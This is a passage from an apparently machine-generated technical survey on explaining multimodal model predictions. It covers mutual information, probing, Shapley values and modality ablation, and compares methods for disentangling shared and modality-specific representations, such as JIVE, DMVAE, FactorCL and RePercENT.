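# Separating shared and modality-specific representations to explain multimodal predictions

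## What separating the modalities is meant to explain

A multimodal machine-learning model makes one prediction from two or more kinds of input, such as a photograph and a question about it, or a tissue slide and a table of gene activity. To explain such a prediction, researchers try to separate the information the inputs share from the information only one of them carries, and then find out which of this information the prediction depends on. Some build the separation into the model during training, while others look for it in a model that someone else has already trained.

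*DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows why the separation is useful. A model receives a photograph and the question "What is the table made of?" and correctly answers "glass". The photograph shows a glass table, a bottle and a wine glass, so the model could have reached this answer in several ways. It could have used the question alone, if "glass" was a frequent answer to questions about tables during training. It could have used the picture alone, since a picture full of glass objects can raise the score for "glass" whatever the question is. Or it could have linked the word "table" to the table in the picture and identified the material there. If the same wine glass were on a wooden table, only this last method would still give the right answer.

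Every route produces the same word on the original photograph, so neither accuracy nor a careful reading of the output can tell the routes apart. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) point out that, for vision-language models in general, nobody can determine from the output alone whether an answer given with an image present drew on that image.

### How a multimodal model combines its inputs

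A modality is a kind of input, such as images, text, audio or gene expression. An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a vector of numbers, called its representation. A photograph of a table and its caption may both indicate the table's material, while only the photograph shows the colour of the wall behind it. A shared representation is a part of the vector meant to hold only information common to both modalities, such as the material. A modality-specific representation is a part meant to hold only information found in one modality, such as the wall's colour. Most models have entangled representations, which mix both kinds of information across the same numbers.

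Models also differ in where the modalities meet, which engineers call fusion. In late fusion each modality goes through its own network and the results meet near the end. In the plainest version each network produces a score and the model adds the scores up, so that for a text $t$ and an image $v$

$$f(t,v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v).$$

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call such a model additive. Its score is a sum of one function per modality, so each image contributes a fixed amount whatever text comes with it. An additive model therefore cannot link the word "table" to the table in the image. That link requires a joint effect, a part of the output that no such sum can reproduce. Early fusion makes joint effects possible because a single network processes the modalities together from an early stage, but Hessel and Lee warn that the network may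 never learn any if simpler patterns suffice.

Cross-attention is a common way to combine the modalities early. For each word of the question, the network computes a set of weights over the image patches and adds the weighted mix of patch vectors to the word's vector. Often it also updates the patch vectors from the words in the same way. LXMERT, the model that gave the "glass" answer, works like this. After a few such layers, the vector at a word's position also contains image information, so its position doesn't show which modality that information came from.

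CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, keeps its two encoders separate until the last step. Contrastive training pairs images with their own captions and with other images' captions, and adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score high and false pairs score low. The score is a product of the two encoders' vectors, so it is not additive. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) still classes CLIP as late fusion, though "late fusion" and "additive" are loose terms. Contrastive training favours information that the image and caption share, so a wall colour that captions never mention does little to help match images with captions.

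### Three questions with different answers

"Does the photograph matter?" can mean three things: whether the photograph is related to the right answer in the data, whether the model's representation of the photograph contains the relevant information, and whether the model uses that information when it predicts. A toy example shows how these differ.

In a hypothetical dataset of table photographs, half the tables are glass and half are wood. Each photograph has a caption that correctly names the material, and the wall behind the table is white or blue at random. The task is to name the material. The image encoder outputs two numbers, $m$ for the material (1 for glass, 0 for wood) and $c$ for the wall. The text encoder outputs one number, $t$, which is 1 if the caption contains "glass" and 0 otherwise. The model's score for "glass" is $t$, and it answers "glass" when the score exceeds one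 half, so it is always right.

Mutual information answers the question about the data. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$ and $H(Y \mid X)$ is what remains of it once $X$ is known. With glass and wood equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. The photograph removes all of it, and so does the caption, so each carries one bit about the label. Together they still carry one bit, because it is the same bit. (Partial information decomposition, or PID, is a way of keeping account of such overlaps.) The wall carries none. The calculation involves no model at all, only the collection of tables.

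To answer the question about the representation, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the frozen representation. A probe on $(m, c)$ recovers both the material and the wall colour without error, although the wall has nothing to do with the label. If the encoder had kept only $c$, the photograph would still carry its bit of information about the label, but the representation would not. The representation cannot contain information about the label that is missing from the photograph, because the encoder sees only the photograph.

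A flexible probe can succeed through its own capacity rather than through anything in the representation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend simple probes and a control task, in which the same probe is trained on random labels for comparison. Even a clean success doesn't show that the model uses the information, because probing measures availability in a representation, "not causal use" (*What do your logits know?*, 2026).

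A model uses an input if changing that input changes the output. Replacing the photograph of a glass table with one of a wooden table, while keeping the caption the same, doesn't change the toy model's score. The model therefore doesn't use the photograph, even though the photograph alone determines the answer in the data and the representation encodes that answer explicitly.

Shapley values turn this kind of test into a number for each input. They come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among cooperating players. Here the players are inputs and the payout is the model's output. An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all orders in which the inputs can be added. With two inputs there are only two orders, so

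$$\phi_{\text{photo}} = \tfrac12\,[v(\text{photo}) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[v(\text{photo, caption}) - v(\text{caption})],$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when the model has only the inputs in $S$. Since the model always needs some value for a missing input, somebody has to decide what to fill in, and the three questions come back at this point.

Suppose the photograph shows a glass table. If we fill in captions from the whole collection, regardless of the photograph, $v(\varnothing)$ and $v(\text{photo})$ are both 0.5, and $v(\text{caption})$ and $v(\text{photo, caption})$ are both 1. The photograph's Shapley value is then 0, as it should be for an input that the model ignores. If we instead fill in only captions that occur with such photographs, they all contain "glass", so $v(\text{photo})$ rises to 1 and the photograph's Shapley value rises to 0.25, the same as the caption's.

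Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither option is a mistake. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responds to, so they need the first option. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares about the disease rather than one model, so they may prefer the second. The drawback of the first option is that it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a glass table captioned as wood. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that the model must then extrapolate to regions where it had little or no training data. The Shapley values in the rest of this section use the first option because they are meant to show what the model uses.

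### Why removing a modality does not settle it

The obvious test is cruder: take one modality away and see how far accuracy falls. For images the measure is

$$V = \text{Acc}(\text{image, text}) - \text{Acc}(\varnothing, \text{text}).$$

Two more toy models show how little this can reveal. One keeps the original task but averages the inputs, so its score is $\tfrac12 m + \tfrac12 t$. The other has a new task, which is to judge whether a caption naming a random material fits the photograph. Its score is 1 for a fit and 0 otherwise. In the first two models, a blank input makes its encoder output 0.5, and the model guesses at random if the score is exactly 0.5. The matching model answers "no fit" whenever an input is blank. The last three columns are for a photograph of a glass table with a caption that contains "glass".

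| Model | Accuracy without photo | Accuracy without caption | Shapley value, photo | Shapley value, caption | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average of both | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Does the caption fit? | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Blanking the photograph lowers the performance of neither the caption-only model nor the averaging model, even though half of the averaging model's score comes from the photograph. The averaging model can still rely on the caption. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that unchanged performance after erasing information inside a network does not show that the information was unused, because a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour.

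The opposite error appears in the caption column. Removing the caption lowers accuracy by 50 points in both the caption-only model, where the caption contains the entire answer, and the matching model, where the caption by itself contains no information about the label. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) object to accuracy-based measures in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* because a drop in accuracy can't show whether a modality is informative by itself or only in combination with another.

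Shapley values fix the first problem but not the second. They credit the photo and the caption with 0.25 each in both the averaging model and the matching model, although the first adds its inputs and the second only compares them. The two models differ in their joint effect, here $v(\text{photo, caption}) - v(\text{photo}) - v(\text{caption}) + v(\varnothing)$, which has to be measured separately.

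Parcalabescu and Frank add two ways that $V$ can fail on single examples. If the model answers wrongly both with and without the image, $V$ is zero, even if the model relied heavily on the image and misread it. If the task is to judge whether a caption fits an image, a model that correctly rejects a mismatched pair will usually also reject it with the image blanked, so $V$ is zero even though the model may have decided by comparing the image with the caption.

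Retraining the model also changes what an experiment measures. Blanking the captions given to an already trained caption-only model reduces its accuracy to chance, but a new model trained without captions would learn to use the photographs and score 100%. Blanking therefore tests how the existing model uses captions, while retraining tests what can be predicted from the remaining data. *Lluna* (2026), which deals with models that must handle missing modalities, makes this distinction about its own Shapley values. They describe a fixed model, not the effect of retraining without an input. Comparing a multimodal model with separately trained text-only and image-only models is even weaker evidence of how the model uses its inputs. Hessel and Lee call this comparison rather indirect, since small differences in performance can come from random seeds or from a more thorough search for good training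 settings.

Large models complicate tests that remove the image, because they may answer as if it were still there. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "mirage" for an answer that describes an image nobody supplied, with no sign of doubt. It distinguishes asking the question as if the image were there from telling the model that there is no image and asking it to guess. Accuracy can differ between these two prompts, so a reported drop is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

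Removing a modality is still a quick first check. A large drop in performance shows that the trained model depended on that modality somehow, but people tend to read too much into a small drop.

### Which route is open

Anyone with the data set can study what the data contain. How the other two questions can be studied depends on access to the model. Training the model offers the most control, but where retraining is difficult, as with large pretrained models, Liang, Zadeh and Morency (2022), in *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning*, recommend methods that can be applied after training. Some of these require the model's internal representations, which companies often do not expose in deployed systems. The sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Other methods require only queries,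 though most of these work properly only if the model returns a score for each possible answer and not just the answer.

| What the reader can do | Route | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Train separate shared and modality-specific representations, check them, then trace the prediction to them | What each part holds, and which parts the prediction uses |
| Read its internals | Probe the representations or extract features with a sparse autoencoder, then alter them and watch the output | What the representations hold; what the model uses, if altering them changes the output |
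| Only query it | Swap or mask inputs, compute Shapley values, split the scores into single-modality and joint effects | What the output depends on, but not what the representations hold |

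## Training encoders to keep shared and modality-specific information apart

Developers can reserve separate parts of a multimodal model for shared and modality-specific information before training it. Usually, each modality's encoder has two branches, one for information it shares with the other modalities and one for information only it carries. A prediction head, the small network that produces the answer, takes the outputs of all the branches as input.

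PriMD, which recognises emotions from text, audio and video, is a recent example. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Disentangled Learning for Incomplete Multimodal Emotion Recognition*, write $H^m$ for the encoder's output for modality $m$ and compute

$$S^m = \psi_s(H^m), \qquad P^m = \psi_p(H^m), \qquad \hat y = \Phi(\text{all } S^m \text{ and } P^m, \text{ concatenated}).$$

The branches $\psi_s$ and $\psi_p$ are two small networks with the same input, and nothing in this structure makes one of them "shared". Both could learn exactly the same vector. Take the photographs of glass and wooden tables again, with captions that name the material but never the wall colour. The shared branch ought to hold the material and the photograph's own branch the wall colour, and only the training objective can bring this about. It is usually a weighted sum,

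$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{together}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{apart}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{rec}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ counts prediction errors, $L_{\text{together}}$ pulls the modalities' shared parts towards each other, $L_{\text{apart}}$ penalises dependence between shared and specific parts, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how badly the parts rebuild the input. Few models use all four.

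### Linear ancestors

The idea is much older than neural networks. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in the 1930s, takes two tables of measurements on the same subjects, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and finds weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ that maximise $\text{Corr}(X_1\omega_1, X_2\omega_2)$. The two weighted sums are a small shared representation. CCA does not model the information that remains in each table, and Murden, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretive JIVE* that the classic version does not work when a table has more variables than subjects.

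JIVE, short for "joint and individual variation explained", adds the missing place. Lock, Hoadley and colleagues (2013), in *Joint and individual variation explained (JIVE) for integrated analysis*, write each data matrix, with one column per sample, as

$$X_i = J_i + A_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

a joint part, an individual part and noise. The joint parts, stacked on top of each other, have a low rank, meaning that a few patterns across the samples generate all of them. Each individual part also has a low rank, and its sample patterns must be orthogonal to the joint ones. This last condition costs nothing, because anyone can rewrite a decomposition of this form to satisfy it, and it makes the split unique. The algorithm subtracts its current estimate of the individual parts and fits the joint part to the remainder, then does the reverse, and repeats until the error stops falling. Permutation tests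 choose the ranks.

Lock and colleagues applied JIVE to 234 glioblastoma tumours, using measurements of 23,293 genes and 534 microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. They found five joint patterns, which accounted for 23% of the variation in the microRNAs and 14% of the variation in gene expression. Structure specific to gene expression accounted for 58% of its variation. The amount of variation a part accounts for is evidently a poor guide to its relevance, because the four known tumour subtypes showed up clearly in the joint part and hardly at all in the individual parts. Other researchers had defined the subtypes by clustering gene expression, so gene expression was expected to contain them, but they could easily have fallen within the 58% specific to it.

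Murden and colleagues show that a later version of JIVE amounts to compressing each table by principal component analysis and then running CCA on the compressed tables. In their simulations, the method tended to find too few joint patterns when the user kept too many components per table.

### Shared-private autoencoders

JIVE builds its patterns from weighted sums, but a concept like "glass" is not a weighted sum of pixels. An autoencoder replaces the sums with two networks, an encoder that compresses the input and a decoder that rebuilds it. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a probability distribution over the compressed, or latent, variables. The training objective penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between this distribution and a fixed prior, which limits how much information the latent variables can carry. In *Disentangling by Partitioning*, Hsu and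 Glass (2018) gave shared and modality-dependent factors separate latent variables, whereas most earlier multimodal work had kept only the shared factors.

DMVAE, from Lee and Pavlovic (2021), in *Private-Shared Disentangled Multimodal VAE for Learning of Latent Representations*, became a common building block. Each encoder outputs a private latent $z_{p_i}$ and an estimate of the shared latent $z_s$. DMVAE combines the estimates as a product of experts,

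$$q(z_s \mid x_1, x_2) \propto p(z_s)\, q(z_s \mid x_1)\, q(z_s \mid x_2),$$

which for Gaussian distributions is a weighted average in which the more certain encoder counts for more. If a modality is missing, its factor drops out. *A tutorial on multi-view autoencoders using the multi-view-AE library* (2024) gives this product as the difference between DMVAE and the otherwise similar MMVAE+, which averages the encoders' distributions instead.

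The decoder for $x_i$ receives $z_{p_i}$ together with a shared latent from the same modality, the product, or the other modality alone. Rebuilding one modality from another's shared latent is called cross-reconstruction. *Chromatic fusion* (Geenjaar, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) applies DMVAE to just two brain-imaging modalities at a time, which already takes six reconstruction terms and five KL terms.

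Lee and Pavlovic tested the design on pairs of images that had only a digit in common, one handwritten and one photographed on a house. They took the shared latent from one image, sampled the private latent at random, generated an image of the other kind and used a classifier to identify its digit. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Version of DMVAE | Handwritten to house number | House number to handwritten |
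|---|---|---|
| Full model | 88.1% | 83.7% |
| No product of experts | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| No cross-reconstruction | 83.2% | 12.8% |
| No private latents | 12.4% | 82.7% |

Removing the private latents severely degrades the generation of house numbers from handwritten digits, and removing cross-reconstruction severely degrades the reverse. Dropping the product of experts lowers the score by less than seven points in either direction. House numbers vary a lot in style, and without private latents the model has no way to represent that style when the shared latent comes from a plain handwritten digit. The house-number encoder is poor at extracting the digit from a cluttered photograph unless it is also trained to help generate a handwritten one.

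*Disentangling shared and private latent factors in multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (2024) goes further and treats accurate cross-modal prediction as the measure of separation, arguing that it requires a shared part free of modality-specific information. That seems too strong. If the photograph's shared part held both the material and the wall colour, a caption decoder could still produce a perfect caption by using only the material. Accurate cross-modal prediction does show that the shared part contains what the modalities have in common.

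### Why reconstruction alone does not separate

A photograph in the toy example carries two bits, one for the material and one for the wall. An autoencoder can rebuild the photograph equally well whether the shared part holds the material and the specific part holds the wall, or the specific part holds both.

Zhang, Shen and Wang (2025), in *Disentanglement of Variations with Multi-modal Generative Modeling*, express the problem with the chain rule of mutual information. Let $x$ be the photograph, $w$ its private part and $z$ the shared part computed from the caption. Then

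$$I(z, w; x) = I(z; x) + I(w; x \mid z).$$

Training for reconstruction raises the left side, which is 2 bits whenever the parts suffice to rebuild the photograph. The intended solution splits this as 1 + 1. If $z$ is empty and $w$ holds everything, the split is 0 + 2. If $z$ holds the material and $w$ holds both the material and the wall, the split is 1 + 1 again, so both terms are the same with or without the duplicate.

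Cross-reconstruction helps, provided that the decoder cannot get the shared content from the private latent. In DMVAE's training objective, the private latent in the cross-reconstruction term comes from the target image's own encoder, so a private latent that contained the digit would also satisfy this term. DMVAE limits this mainly by keeping the private latent small. Lee and Pavlovic used one private dimension for handwritten digits and four for house numbers, against ten shared dimensions. MMVAE+ addresses the problem more directly by replacing a photograph's private latent with a random draw when it reconstructs the photograph from the caption's shared latent. The decoder can then get information about the photograph only from the shared latent.

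This method keeps the shared part from being empty, but the private part may still hold a copy of the shared information. To discourage this, Zhang, Shen and Wang's model, IDMVAE, combines the shared part of one photograph with the private part of another, generates a new image from the mixture and encodes that image. Suppose the shared part encodes "glass" and the private part from the other photograph also encodes "wood". The new image can show only one material, so at least one of the parts is different after re-encoding, and the loss penalises the difference. How well this works depends on the quality of the decoder that generates the images.

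Vo, Martínez-García and Valera (2026) keep the random draw in *Hölder++* but change the order of inference. Their encoder first estimates the shared latent, then uses it together with the input to estimate the private latent, so the private latent doesn't need to repeat shared information. They call this disentanglement by design, in contrast to auxiliary losses such as DMVAE's, which need careful tuning. The design encourages separation but doesn't guarantee it, because the private encoder still sees the whole input.

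### Pulling the shared parts together

The simplest alignment loss is a distance between the modalities' shared representations. PriMD averages $\lVert S^m - S^n \rVert^2$ over all pairs of modalities. This loss is zero if every encoder outputs the same vector for every input, which would make the shared representations useless, so another term must keep information in them.

A contrastive loss rules out the constant by comparing true pairs with mismatched ones. IDMVAE maximises

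$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\phi(z_m, z_n)}{\phi(z_m, z_n) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \phi(z_m, \bar z_n^{\,j})}\right], \qquad \phi(a,b) = \exp\left(\frac{a^\top b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}\right),$$

where the $\bar z_n^{\,j}$ come from $k$ other examples in the batch. This estimator, known as InfoNCE, serves as a lower bound on mutual information, so raising it pushes shared information into both vectors. But as Zhang and colleagues note, it does not guarantee that private information stays out. The wall colour can remain in the photograph's shared part if it does not disturb the comparison much.

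In *Learning Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information Estimation*, Sanchez, Serrurier and Ortner (2019) ran an ablation in which matching each image with its partner's shared part mattered far more than forcing the two shared parts to be equal. They trained on pairs of images that showed the same digit in random colours, and maximised the mutual information between each image and the shared part computed from its partner. A new classifier could then read the digit from the shared part with 94.5% accuracy but the background colour with only 8.2%, about chance for twelve colours. When they instead matched each image with its own shared part, colour accuracy rose to 99.99%. Removing a distance loss between the two shared parts had little effect (92.4% for the digit).

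### Pushing the parts apart

In the formulas below, the matrices $S$ and $P$ hold one modality's shared and specific vectors, respectively, with one row for each of the $N$ examples in a batch and each column's mean subtracted.

**Orthogonality.** The cheapest penalty is the sum of squared covariances between the coordinates of the two parts,

$$L_{\perp} = \left\lVert \tfrac{1}{N} S^\top P \right\rVert_F^2 .$$

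This penalty corresponds to JIVE's condition on the sample patterns, but it is much weaker for a nonlinear network because covariance measures only linear dependence. If $s$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and $p = s^2$, their covariance is zero although $s$ determines $p$ completely. The encoders can also lower the penalty just by shrinking their outputs. *RePercENT* (Rizou, Frossard and Thanou, 2026) avoids this by standardising the coordinates first. Another kind of orthogonality loss makes each example's two vectors perpendicular, which is weaker still because $(a, 0)$ and $(0, a)$ are perpendicular but contain the same number.

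**Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).** PriMD uses a penalty that also reacts to nonlinear dependence,

$$\text{HSIC}(S,P) = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\text{Tr}(K_S\, C\, K_P\, C), \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

Each entry of $K_S$ measures the similarity between two examples' shared vectors, falling from 1 towards 0 as the vectors move apart. $K_P$ does the same for the specific vectors. HSIC is large when examples with similar shared parts also tend to have similar specific parts. With PriMD's Gaussian-shaped similarity and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the parts are independent, so it detects dependence such as $p = s^2$. Its weakness is its sensitivity to the width of the similarity function. If the width is tiny, each example is similar only to itself, and the penalty equals $1/(N-1)$ regardless of the encoders' outputs. If the width is huge, all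 examples appear alike and the penalty approaches zero.

**Distance correlation.** This measure needs no width. Let $D_S$ and $D_P$ hold the distances between all pairs of examples, and set $A = C D_S C$ and $B = C D_P C$. Then

$$\text{dCor}^2(S,P) = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}^2\,\sum_{ij}B_{ij}^2}} .$$

It lies between 0 and 1, does not change when a part is rescaled, and with unlimited data is also zero only when the parts are independent. With small batches of long vectors, however, the estimate can be well above zero even for independent parts, and the penalty then responds to noise in the estimate.

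**Adversarial training.** Sanchez and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator $D$, to tell real pairs of shared and exclusive parts from pairs they have shuffled across images. The discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(s)p(e)}[\log D(s,e)] + \mathbb{E}_{p(s,e)}[\log(1 - D(s,e))]$$

while the encoder of the exclusive part $e$ minimises it. If even the best possible discriminator can only guess, the parts are independent. On the coloured digits, a classifier could read the digit from the exclusive part with 13.2% accuracy, where chance was 10%. The same test gave 71.6% for an earlier image-translation model. Real handwriting was harder. The shared part was supposed to capture the writer and leave out the word, but a classifier still recognised the word 9.9% of the time, against an ideal of about 1%.

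The weight of the adversarial term also has to be tuned carefully. With a weight of zero, shared attributes could still be read from the exclusive part, and with a weight above 0.025, the exclusive part started to lose its own attributes. If the discriminator is too weak, the encoder can fool it without removing the dependence.

**Mutual-information bounds.** A lower bound such as InfoNCE is the wrong tool for reducing mutual information, because the bound can fall while the information stays where it was. Sanchez and colleagues found that the estimator they used for maximising failed to converge when they tried to minimise with it, which is why they turned to the discriminator. Minimising calls for an upper bound. For the shared part $s_{ij}$ that modality $i$ has in common with modality $j$, Rizou and colleagues use

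$$I(s_{ij}; X_i \mid X_j) \le \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(s_{ij}\mid X_i)\,\Vert\, p(s_{ji}\mid X_j)\big)\right],$$

which penalises anything in the photograph's shared part that the caption's encoder could not have predicted. Another upper bound, CLUB, is less dependable. In tests with Gaussian data, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, found that its estimate collapsed to zero as the number of dimensions grew, which would make a strong dependence look harmless.

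All of these penalties are also low when a part carries no information, because a constant vector is independent of everything. The task, contrastive or reconstruction term therefore has to make the parts informative.

### FactorCL: unique information as a target

Standard contrastive learning rewards only what the modalities have in common. This is enough if the task depends on nothing else, an assumption that Liang and colleagues call multi-view redundancy. Their method, FactorCL, drops the assumption and splits the information that two inputs carry about a task $Y$ into

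$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \underbrace{I(X_1;X_2) - I(X_1;X_2\mid Y)}_{S} + \underbrace{I(X_1;Y\mid X_2)}_{U_1} + \underbrace{I(X_2;Y\mid X_1)}_{U_2}.$$

If the task is to name the table's material, $S$ is one bit and both unique terms are zero. If the task is to name the wall colour, $S$ is zero and the photograph's unique term is one bit, so an ideal contrastive representation, which keeps only shared information, is useless. Oddly, $S$ can be negative when the task depends on a comparison. If a caption names a random material and the task is to say whether it fits the photograph, $S$ is −1 bit, but no representation can hold a negative amount of information.

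FactorCL trains four encoders, a shared and a unique one for each modality. The unique term for the first modality expands to

$$U_1 = I(X_1;Y) - I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2\mid Y),$$

so training rewards information about the task, subtracts what the other modality also has, and adds back the part of the overlap that had nothing to do with the task. FactorCL replaces every positive term with the InfoNCE lower bound and every negative term with an upper bound. The upper bound reuses the network $f^*$ that scores pairs for InfoNCE, and takes the average score of true pairs minus the average score of mismatched ones. It costs almost nothing extra, but the proof that it really is an upper bound assumes an optimal $f^*$.

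Without labels, altered copies of the inputs replace $Y$. The alterations should change everything except what matters for the task. For a picture of a car on a highway with the caption "The car is as fast as a cheetah", FactorCL may flip the picture but not crop it, because cropping could remove the road that suggests speed. On figurative language like this, such careful alterations gave 95.2% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for independent ones. A simpler method, which adds a contrastive loss within each modality to the usual one between modalities, also reached 95.2%.

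To measure how separate the resulting parts are, Liang and colleagues generated data from known latent vectors and estimated how much information each representation held about those vectors. The table gives their results for the first modality, in bits.

| Representation | About the vector unique to modality 1 | About the shared vector |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contrastive (SimCLR) | 4.45 | 12.61 |
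| FactorCL, unique part | 7.83 | 9.47 |
| FactorCL, shared part | 6.25 | 10.13 |

They conclude that the factorisation succeeds, and FactorCL does preserve more unique information than SimCLR. But its two parts differ only in how much shared and unique information each holds. The "unique" part holds more about the shared vector than about the unique one, perhaps because no term in the objective directly compares the two parts of a modality. A prediction that relies on the "unique" part therefore does not necessarily rely on unique information.

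The evidence that the method predicts well is stronger. With labels, FactorCL reached 76.8% on hospital records, compared with 68.2% when the same objectives were used without separate parts. On sarcasm detection, it reached 69.9% with all parts, but at most 59.4% with only the shared part or only one unique part.

### More than two modalities

With three modalities, "shared" can mean shared by all three or by only two. A tissue slide, gene activity and a clinical record may all indicate how aggressive a tumour is, while another property may appear only in the slide and the gene activity. In general, $M$ modalities have $2^M - 1$ possible parts of information, one for each non-empty subset of modalities, and each modality belongs to $2^{M-1}$ of these subsets.

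PriMD avoids this by using a single shared part, which it aligns across all three modalities. This leaves no suitable place for information common to only two of them. Putting it in the shared part disturbs the alignment with the third modality, and putting it in the specific parts duplicates it.

For each modality $i$ and each other modality $j$, RePercENT learns $s_{ij}$, the information they share, and $u_{ij}$, the information in $i$ that $j$ lacks. With $M$ modalities, that makes $2(M-1)$ parts per modality. Both schemes need four parts per modality when there are three modalities, but RePercENT needs six instead of eight when there are four, and 18 instead of 512 when there are ten. The drawback is that the parts overlap. Information about a tumour that is present in all three cancer modalities ends up both in what the slide shares with the genes and in what it shares with the clinical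 record, and no part isolates it.

The larger practical saving is in the number of encoders. FactorCL and similar methods train a separate encoder for every part, so the number of encoders in a pairwise version would grow with $M^2$. Rizou and colleagues use one module per modality, on top of a frozen pretrained model that turns the input into a sequence of vectors, such as one per image patch. The module contains a learned vector, or latent slot, for each part. Labels added to the slot mark which pair it belongs to and whether it is for shared or unique content. Each slot collects information from the sequence by attention. The two slots of a pair compete for each input vector, so a patch that goes mostly to the shared slot contributes less to the unique one.

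For modality $i$ in each pair, training maximises a weighted sum of

$$I(s_{ij};X_j) - \beta\, I(s_{ij};X_i\mid X_j) \quad\text{and}\quad I(u_{ij}, s_{ji};X_i) - \lambda\, I(u_{ij};s_{ji}).$$

The second expression pairs the slide's unique part with the genes' shared part. The two must identify the slide together, so training favors a unique part that encodes what the genes cannot supply. InfoNCE estimates the positive terms, the KL bound replaces the first penalty, and the covariance penalty replaces the second, which can leave nonlinear overlap between $u_{ij}$ and $s_{ji}$.

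On synthetic data with known parts, RePercENT and one multi-encoder baseline recovered every part, while two other baselines collapsed as the number of modalities grew. On real data its main advantage is cost. In two-modality tests on text and video, where older methods could compete, the accuracies were:

| Method | Sentiment (MOSI) | Emotion (MOSEI) | Humour (UR-FUNNY) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
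| FactorCL | 52.9% | 75.7% | 58.8% | 22.0M |
| FOCAL | 60.9% | 77.8% | 62.7% | 17.7M |
| DisentangledSSL, which learns the shared part first | 65.4% | 74.3% | 61.6% | 17.7M |
| RePercENT | 62.6% | 78.0% | 63.0% | 7.3M |

RePercENT's lead over FOCAL on emotion and humour is smaller than the spread between training runs. RePercENT needed about one sixteenth as much computation as DisentangledSSL, the method that needed the second least.

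The three-modality task was to choose which of four images fits a figurative phrase. RePercENT scored 44.1% overall and a fine-tuned CLIP scored 41.7%. RePercENT did better on idioms and metaphors but clearly worse on similes (61.9% against 70.2%), where the picture tends to match the words directly. Without the slot labels and the competition between slots, its score fell to 40.3%.

The cancer data cover ten tumour types and four modalities, with 4,585 patients for training. A classifier on the original molecular vectors recognised only 2.8% of cases of one kidney cancer and 2.9% of lower-grade gliomas. With RePercENT's shared and unique parts, it recognised 62.2% and 52.8%. On slides, recognition improved for most types but fell for breast cancer, from 95.4% to 81.6% at best. Part of the gain may come from additional training on this data set, because the original vectors came from a frozen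 model. The kidney result is also little evidence of separation, since the unique part alone scored 60.6% and the shared part alone 60.4%. Either the cancer type is present in both kinds of information or one part has leaked into the other.

Rizou and colleagues tested for leakage on the emotion data by trying to reconstruct one modality from the other's unique part. Reconstruction failed equally for RePercENT and the three methods they compared it with, so this test does not distinguish between them. However, the shared parts of the two modalities agreed far better in RePercENT, with a similarity score of 0.84, compared with 0.12 for the best of the other methods.

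Because each module receives only its own modality, its parts remain available when another modality is missing. As Rizou and colleagues withheld more slides, RePercENT's performance declined much less than that of models that fuse the modalities.

### Choosing a method

JIVE is the natural starting point for data with a few hundred samples and thousands of variables, because its solution is unique once the ranks are set and it has no penalty weights to tune. The nonlinear methods need more paired data, although frozen pretrained encoders, as used in RePercENT, reduce this need. HSIC and distance correlation compare all pairs of examples in a batch, so they are best suited to large batches. A covariance penalty is easier to estimate from small batches but misses more kinds of dependence.

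FactorCL is much more accurate when trained with labels. It scored 69.9% on sarcasm with them and 55.8% without, and 70.7% and 52.9% on MOSI sentiment. But parts trained for one task may drop information that task does not need. For example, a model trained to name the material might not keep the wall colour in any part, and would then need retraining to answer questions about walls.

Without labels, FactorCL depends on knowing which changes to the input don't affect the task. These are fairly easy to identify for photographs of cars but much less obvious for a table of gene activity. Reconstruction doesn't require this knowledge because it tries to keep everything, so a shared-private autoencoder with random private draws suits someone who wants to catalogue what both modalities contain. But it also uses capacity on details that no prediction will need.

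All of these methods can be used with two modalities. With three or more, a single shared part is enough for studying what all the modalities have in common. A researcher who wants to know whether the slide makes the gene test redundant needs the pairwise parts, but the slide's "unique" part relative to the genes may still contain information that is also in the clinical record.

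## When shared and modality-specific information cannot be cleanly separated

For many pairs of inputs, no representation can contain everything the two modalities have in common and nothing else, however well the model is trained. Methods such as FactorCL and RePercENT aim for such a representation.

### Minimum Necessary Information

Let $Z$ be a representation that an encoder computes from the first modality, $X_1$, alone. It captures the Minimum Necessary Information (MNI) between the two modalities if

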